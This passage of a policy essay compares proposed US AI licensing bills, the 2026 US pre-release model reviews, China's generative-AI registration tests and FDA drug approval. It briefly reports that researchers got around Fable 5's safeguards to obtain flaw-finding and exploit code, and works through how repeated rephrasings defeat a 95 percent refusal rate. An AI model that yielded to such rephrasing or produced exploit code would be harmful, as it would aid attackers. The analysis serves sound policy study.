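The FRONTIER Act has some of the same protections. The government receives the evaluator's report at the same time as the company, and can order a new assessment to check the findings. The bill forbids any payment to the annual auditors that depends on the result. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed evaluators to the Under Secretary, and has Congress's own auditors report every year on whether these evaluators are independent. A simple further step would be to have the Under Secretary assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers.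 Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

Evaluators could also be public employees. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Government evaluators would not need to please a developer to keep their jobs. Britain's AISI shows that employing evaluators publicly is feasible, but governments have to compete with companies that can pay the same few experts far more.

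The industry could also run its own regulator, supervised by a government agency. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private body, funded by its members' fees, that writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An AI regulator of this kind could pay enough to hire good experts and could update its tests quickly.

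But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. An AI version might have five or six important members, and each could threaten to withhold money or cooperation. They would also share an interest in keeping the rules light for themselves and costly for newcomers. The supervising agency would need enough expertise to notice weak rules and the power to replace them, and a government with that much expertise could do much of the evaluating itself.

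### The bills in December 2026

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although he and Trahan are still talking. Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, have proposed the SAFE AI Act. They announced an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since published a draft for discussion.

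| Proposal | Who would evaluate models? | How could the government keep a model off the market? | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model; there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan; no Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate |
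| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; models must meet government standards | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier, with evaluators testing models before a company used them internally. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but see a serious drawback in its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

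The draft would also let a federal AI testing centre limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. A permit for a finished model could not do this, because the danger would lie in how the company made the model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and replace the permit with a ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Developers could not earn an exemption with good test results. The ban would therefore not rely on weak safety evidence, but lawmakers would still have to define what they were banning. The libertarian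 magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definition would cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress.

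## Reviews before release in the United States and China

While Congress debated permits, the American and Chinese governments were already examining some models before their public release. The White House describes its programme as voluntary and China's internet regulator describes its own as registration, but neither calls its programme licensing.

Drug approval has five features to look for in the US and Chinese reviews: required tests, known criteria, a decision based on the evidence, written reasons for a refusal, and a chance to contest it.

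### From Mythos to the executive order

The American reviews grew out of a fear of hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and limited access to organisations that could use it to protect their systems. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, later complained that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

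In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The White House was then drafting an executive order. The Information reported that, under the draft, companies would share models with the government up to 90 days before public release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony planned for 21 May. He said America was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported.

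The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It shortened the earlier version's 90 days to 30. Neither version made the review compulsory, so neither included the veto central to Hassett's comparison.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order's 30-day period runs before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, though news reports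 often describe the period as the time before public release.

The order does not say what officials should do if a model worries them. It has no pass mark, no duty to give reasons and no procedure for appeal. Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models do not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review ran past 30 days.

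Just Security's article criticizes the review for being voluntary but praises the choice to measure hacking ability. Hacking is a good place to begin because testers can check whether a model exploited a software flaw, whereas experts disagree about how to tell whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But such a test measures only what the model can do, and a regulator also has to judge whether the safeguards will stop criminals from using that ability. The first major dispute, ten days after the order, was about safeguards.

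### The order that withdrew Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

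The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

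If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Outsiders should treat Anthropic's account with caution because the company wanted the order lifted, but they have no official findings to compare it with. Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had all examined Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. It warned that all new releases would essentially stop if the government recalled models over narrow bypasses like this one.

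Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

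The department had used export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two powers cited in the letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company it needs a licence for a particular export because foreign military intelligence might obtain it. The law firm found a factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide.

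Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because the user receives only an answer and the weights stay on the developer's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. The Harvard Law Review describes the question as unsettled. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department's retreat may have left the court little to decide.

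The FDA can also take a drug off the market, but under a law written for that purpose. The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would have a similar legal basis, and developers could request a hearing. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the letter. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

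### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

As OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a few partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computers against attack. OpenAI had tested Sol, the strongest version, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, where it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

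CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. A White House official rejected that description, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

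OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The process was quick, with general release 13 days after the limited launch. Outsiders don't know what CAISI found or what OpenAI changed, so they can't judge whether the delay made the model safer. When the FDA approves a drug, by contrast, doctors get a label that summarizes the trial findings.

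### A framework that nobody may read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not release the document, the test measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials described the framework to a few companies the next day. People who attended the briefings said it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". It was also unclear who could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

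Open-weight models are exempt, although nobody can recall them after release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told the companies that the reviews might later cover these models.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which flaws worry the government. But publishing the rules on which models need a review, how long it lasts and who decides would help attackers very little. The FDA publishes its procedures while keeping trade secrets confidential. Semafor reported a more immediate problem, that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the programme.

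Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal. The group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government blacked out almost all of the first 132 pages it handed over (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

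In late September, the White House asked that the United States review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so a delay could leave developers with one fewer independent check. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

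### Voluntary programme or unwritten licence?

Sriram Krishnan, then the departing White House adviser on AI, gave the official view in July when he said "There will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He argued that an agency that made companies hire a team of lawyers before each release would slow progress. The order supports the official view, since it has no penalty for a developer that declines a review.

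Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now sets the standard for frontier models, decides who gets them early and controls when the public gets them. OpenAI accepted the limited launch two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market. Conner thinks no developer could see the next request as optional.

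Some free-market critics agree with him. Adam Thierer, who had opposed an "FDA for algorithms", told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an unpublished testing regime conflicts with the rule of law.

Conner describes the government as punishing companies that do not comply. But the order against Anthropic isn't clear evidence that officials punish companies for refusing a review, because Anthropic had worked with the government on tests before it released Fable 5. The order does show that officials can remove a model within hours, and a company would have to consider that when deciding whether to decline a request.

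Section 3(c) offers less protection than the White House suggests. It states that the order itself does not create a licensing power, but it does not limit officials' powers under other laws, including the export law they used ten days later.

So the review is officially voluntary, but a developer would take a large risk by treating it as optional. Conner accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a power without public rules. For example, he imagines the government secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that the government must disclose and that courts can review. *The Many Open Questions*, an October article (Conner, 2026), reported that it was still unclear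 which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

### China's registration system

China's system is older, compulsory and much better documented. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer the public in China services generating text, images, audio or video. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials take this category to include almost any public chatbot.

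The provider first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff used to label training data. Local officials examine the application and pass it to the national office. In Chinese law, registration is a lighter procedure than a licence because it means filing information with an authority, but in practice a company waits for the CAC to accept the filing before it opens the service to the public. Baidu, one of the first companies to have its filing accepted, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023.

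The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure. This is a sensible way to handle deployers, because the regulator doesn't have to test the same model again for every app.

The tests come from a technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The government later turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups:

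| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism, spreading pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, reputation or privacy |
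| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong medical information |

It also sets minimum results, which are far more precise than anything the White House has published:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
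| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions, many on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and politics | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test deals with wrongful refusal. A developer could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

The decision is hard to predict even with published pass marks, because officials also put their own questions to the model. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that one company in Hangzhou failed on its first attempt and wasn't given a clear reason. It asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months. The Interim Measures have no appeal procedure of their own. A company could try China's general procedures for challenging official decisions, but it would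 have to challenge the same regulator that must register its next service.

### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

The Chinese tests mainly cover the content of a model's answers. The 31 risks do not include skill at hacking or biology, although an answer with instructions for making a bomb could fail under terrorism or harm to health. Under the 2024 document, providers should watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malicious software and biological or chemical weapons. But the document sets no test for these abilities, so a model that has them could still meet every numerical requirement.

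The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. If a model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon, an attacker who tries 20 different wordings has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting help at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A 5 percent failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, which each do limited harm, but one good answer could be enough for an attacker seeking a weapon.

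The American review covers nearly the opposite. It focuses on a dangerous ability and has no published rules on content. An American system that used China's political categories would also face constitutional limits on controlling speech.

| | New drug in the United States | American AI review | Chinese AI registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | Yes | Officially no | Yes, for most public services |
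| Does it know the criteria? | Largely | Only what officials tell it | Yes, except for officials' own questions |
| What do officials examine? | Benefits and risks for a stated use | Mainly hacking ability and safeguards | Mainly content |
| Must they explain a refusal? | Yes, in writing | No published rule | No rule in the Interim Measures |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes | Not under the executive order, though it can challenge export controls in court | No special procedure |

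China's procedure is closer to drug approval, because a company must submit test results and wait for an official decision. The American tests, however, cover more of what a regulator would need to know about catastrophic misuse.

In the earlier example, a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The American review might detect this danger before release if the model is closed and its developer takes part, but it would not cover the same model with published weights. In China, the developer could register the model after showing that it gives acceptable answers on history and politics, and regulators might never examine its hacking ability.

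Neither system has a published test for deciding what to do about a model that might help novices make biological weapons. The executive order selects models by their hacking ability alone. The August framework refers more broadly to national security risks, which could include biology, but its text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal happened while OpenAI was still training and testing the model, and a similar accident could fall outside both countries' review systems. China's measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. The American order lets developers involve the government during development but does not require them to report accidents.

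## Arguments against requiring permission first

Some critics of the comparison with drug approval see the FDA as an example to avoid. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, makes this case in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), a response to Hassett's suggestion that officials vet AI like a drug. He objects to keeping every new model off the market until an official approves its release, but supports voluntary testing, technical standards, early access for cybersecurity defenders, and a quick response to concrete threats. His argument builds on the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), which he wrote with Adam Thierer.

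### What slow drug approval cost

Chilson's main example is beta blockers, which reduce the heart's workload. By his account, the FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. He says the agency then waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. He cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths each year.

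The delay was real, though sources differ on the dates. *Structural and Pharmacological Insights into Propranolol* puts the first European registration in April 1964 and approval for angina in 1965, which makes the first delay closer to four years than three. Some histories date the later American approvals a few years before 1978, but even by those dates, angina patients in the United States waited most of a decade longer.

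The number of deaths is less certain. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that another beta blocker, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But according to *Evolution of β-blockers*, practolol was withdrawn after the discovery that it could damage the eyes and skin and scar the membranes around internal organs. Americans did lose by waiting, because safer beta blockers existed, but a fair estimate of the harm from delay also has to subtract the harm that Americans avoided.

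The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 drug amendments cost patients overall. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want to offer more drugs as the market for medicine grows, and that each year they close part of the gap:

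new drugs this year = *k* × (drugs that companies want on the market − drugs already developed)

Peltzman used earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors to estimate how many new drugs companies wanted to introduce, and fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962. He found that *k* was about 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the entire shortfall. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

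The estimate uses only 15 years of data and leaves out any effect of the amendments on safety. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, warn that Peltzman may have overstated the costs by attributing the whole decline to the law. Companies might have already made the easier discoveries, or the thalidomide disaster might have made companies and doctors more cautious.

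Britain is a useful comparison because it had a strong drug industry but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, found that new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain, according to Danzon and Keuffel. Much of the American decline therefore probably had other causes, but the law seems to have made it about twice as large.

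In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees in return for faster decisions, and the results provide better evidence about delay itself. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) reports that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and credits the fee laws with about two-thirds of the drop. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Mary Olson, whose work Danzon and Keuffel summarise, found that faster reviews led to at least 60 percent more reports of serious side effects, but that these offset only 8 to 11 percent of the benefit.

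This research supports Chilson's claim that unnecessary delay causes deaths, but it doesn't justify ending the approval requirement, because Congress shortened the delay with more staff and deadlines while keeping the FDA's veto. Danzon and Keuffel find that since the 1990s the United States has no longer lagged behind the main European markets in launching new drugs.

Chilson also notes that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". But the FDA's decision takes less than a year of that. Danzon and Keuffel attribute the length of drug development mainly to Phase III trials, in which researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability much faster, and developers already run such tests before release. Requiring a new laboratory trial like Active Site's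 for every model would cause a much longer delay, since that project took more than a year.

### Who gets the blame

Critics also argue that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for only one kind of mistake. If an approved drug injures people, reporters can interview the victims and Congress can question the official who approved it. A patient who dies while a good drug is under review may never have heard of the drug. Officials can therefore protect their careers by asking for one more study, even when waiting does more harm. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that an agency can approve too few bad drugs, if avoiding them means holding back many good ones.

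Officials also face pressure to approve drugs. An oral history from the FDA describes a 1974 hearing at which reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unsafe or unproven. Five years later, Congress held hearings on slow approvals, and the agency created a faster route for important drugs, according to an account published by the Cato Institute. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, one of which found faster reviews for drugs whose patients had wealthy advocacy groups and plenty of news coverage. Chilson himself mentions the more than 1,000 patients and activists who protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS drugs. The bias towards delay is probably strongest when patients don't know about the drugs they are missing.

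With AI, the public usually knows which models it is waiting for. In mid-2026, *the once and future fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, named two that users were waiting for, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also have billions of dollars at stake, and a government may want speed for its own reasons. President Trump put off his executive order on AI because he feared losing America's lead over China. And if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, investigators may never identify the model, so the official who approved it may escape blame.

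Some losses from delay would still be invisible, such as when scientists discover a medicine later than they would have with a better model. But officials reviewing AI will probably feel more pressure to hurry than drug reviewers did.

### When a test is worth the wait

Suppose a new model would provide the public with benefits worth *B* a month beyond those of existing models. It also has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs *H*. A three-month test would halve that chance.

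The test costs the public 3*B* in delayed benefits. It cuts the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which prevents an expected loss of 0.005*H*. The test is worthwhile if:

0.005*H* > 3*B*, or *H* > 600*B*

If the model is worth 1 billion dollars a month, the disaster has to cost more than 600 billion. A pandemic could easily cost that much, while an attack on a single hospital would not come close. The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions:

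| Change to the example | Benefits lost | Expected harm prevented | The test pays if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3*B* | 0.005*H* | 600*B* |
| An equally good test takes one month | *B* | 0.005*H* | 200*B* |
| The chance of disaster is 0.1%, not 1% | 3*B* | 0.0005*H* | 6,000*B* |
| The test wrongly holds back one safe model in ten for another year | About 4.2*B* | 0.005*H* | About 840*B* |
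| In 80% of the disasters the test would prevent, attackers use a rival's model instead | 3*B* | 0.001*H* | 3,000*B* |
| The rival's model also gives the public 80% of the benefits | 0.6*B* | 0.001*H* | 600*B* |

The model has a 99 percent chance of being safe, and the test has a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, which would lose 12 months of benefits. False alarms therefore add about 1.2*B* to the expected loss from testing, where *B* is one month of benefits.

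The last two rows show that if a rival will release a similar model anyway, a test is less useful, but the delay is also less harmful because the public can use the rival's model in the meantime. People often argue from the first effect alone that the test is pointless. The developer would still lose business, and a government might care about that if the rival were foreign.

Lasting harm strengthens the case for testing. Suppose an attack does 200*B* of damage at once, too little to justify the three-month test. If it also releases a virus that does 5*B* of damage a month for ten years, the total rises to 800*B* and the test is worthwhile. Releasing a virus is irreversible, unlike delaying a model, which the developer can still release later. But delay can also do permanent harm, such as the death of a patient whom the model would have helped, so *B* has to include that harm.

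The right standard of proof also depends on the stakes. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) cites a calculation suggesting that for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, regulators should accept a 24 to 28 percent chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5 percent. By the same reasoning, a regulator should demand stronger evidence than usual when a mistake could kill thousands of strangers.

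Chilson is right that any safety evaluation should count the benefits lost to delay. He goes too far when he suggests that delaying one frontier model could stop progress across the entire economy. People could keep using the previous model. The chance of disaster is the hardest number to settle. Two experts whose estimates of it differ by a factor of ten can agree on everything else and still disagree about whether to test.

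### Large firms and captured regulators

Opponents also argue that permits protect market leaders. Chilson argues that these companies can hire lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. He and Thierer also fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Companies that help write the rules can make them expensive for competitors. Thierer and Chilson noted that senators warmly received Sam Altman in May 2023, when he asked them to regulate his own industry.

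The drug industry provides some evidence for this worry. Forrest and colleagues cite a study by Olson that found larger, more research-intensive firms received faster approvals between 1990 and 1992. Her later work found that these differences shrank after the fee reforms, and another study found no sign that larger or more politically active firms gained more from the reforms. Danzon and Keuffel report that thousands of small drug firms have also entered the industry, although many sell their discoveries to larger companies before the most expensive trials.

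Size thresholds can protect small AI developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would require only the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator. But a model's danger depends on its abilities, and a small company that found a cheaper way to train a powerful model would escape the evaluation. A threshold based on tested abilities would cover such a company, though small developers would have to pay for at least some tests.

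Thresholds don't prevent regulatory capture, and they might make it easier, because the regulator would deal with only a few powerful companies. Independent funding and published decisions would help more. An informal system would not remove the problem either. When the White House briefed only a few companies on its review framework in August 2026, those companies gained an advantage over everyone else.

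Thierer and Chilson add that a single AI agency would have to understand every industry that uses AI, while existing agencies already have the relevant experts and can recall unsafe products. This is a good argument against a new agency for programs that read X-rays or drive cars. It is much weaker for a general model's ability to design a virus or break into computers, because no industry-specific agency is responsible for that.

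### Models that a permit may not reach

American officials can stop an American company from releasing a model, but they cannot stop a foreign company from publishing one for anyone to download. If American permits were slow, criminals could use a foreign model while honest American companies waited. A criminal who downloaded the model and ran it on their own computer could use it to attack a hospital, and no developer could cut off access.

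A national permit could still give defenders time. If a foreign open-weight model with the same hacking ability appeared six months later, American software companies would have had those six months to repair the flaws it could exploit, but only if defenders got early access. Time would help less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine is much harder than updating software.

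Governments can also regulate companies other than a model's developer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For example, a government could regulate the cloud companies that run a foreign model for customers, but it would find it much harder to control people who run a copy on their own machines.

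Restrictions on open-weight models also have powerful opponents. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering such limits because of Chinese competition, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days of its publication, but Anthropic did not. These companies have commercial interests in the outcome, but open models do let researchers examine a system themselves and let small firms build products without depending on a large developer.

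Exempting open-weight models, as the White House has done, also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing its weights, the one kind of release it cannot undo. A permit system that covers only some models should at least cover open-weight ones.

### Permits and free speech

Chilson's last objection is constitutional. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to stop them, and one justice wrote that the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

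In a rare exception, a federal court in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

Nobody knows whether courts would treat an AI model as speech protected by the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Courts sided with him because programmers use readable code to share ideas. That decision is not binding today, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms for the same reason. They think it probably does not protect weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that people can't read.

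A model's answers have a stronger claim to protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He adds that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse. Mark and Scher agree that courts will probably protect text that people create with AI, but as the user's speech, not the machine's.

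Even if a model counts as speech, the government can sometimes require a permit. A city may require one for a march, for example. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on particular speech from a licensing system, which courts can accept if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- access to court review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

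Courts can be more lenient toward a rule that has nothing to do with what the speech says. A test of whether a model can break into a computer might qualify, because it measures what the model does. A test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon is harder to classify, since the regulator would be judging the content of its answers. If a court decided that this test did regulate content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could succeed, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. A rule about a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail.

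In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. Clear standards and deadlines would also help developers that are not concerned about the First Amendment. The American reviews of 2026 have no published standards or appeal procedure. The FRONTIER Act would improve on them by giving developers a hearing, though it would normally rule out court review of a provisional order. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns more generally that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

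The fourth safeguard conflicts with drug approval, which puts the burden of proof on the company. If courts treated a model as protected speech and required all four safeguards, officials would have to justify refusing permission, even if the developer could not rule out that its model would help novices make a biological weapon.

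## Product-safety rules: standards, self-assessment and recall

Like most products, toys can go on sale without an official's permission. European law sets broad aims, called essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a small child. Standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the work, turn these aims into tests. Under the European toy standard, a part is too small for children under three if it fits completely inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. If a toy passes the tests in the official standards, inspectors must presume that it meets the legal requirements those standards cover. The maker checks the toy, signs a declaration that it complies with the law, and marks it "CE". Inspectors can later demand the records of the maker's checks and can order a recall.

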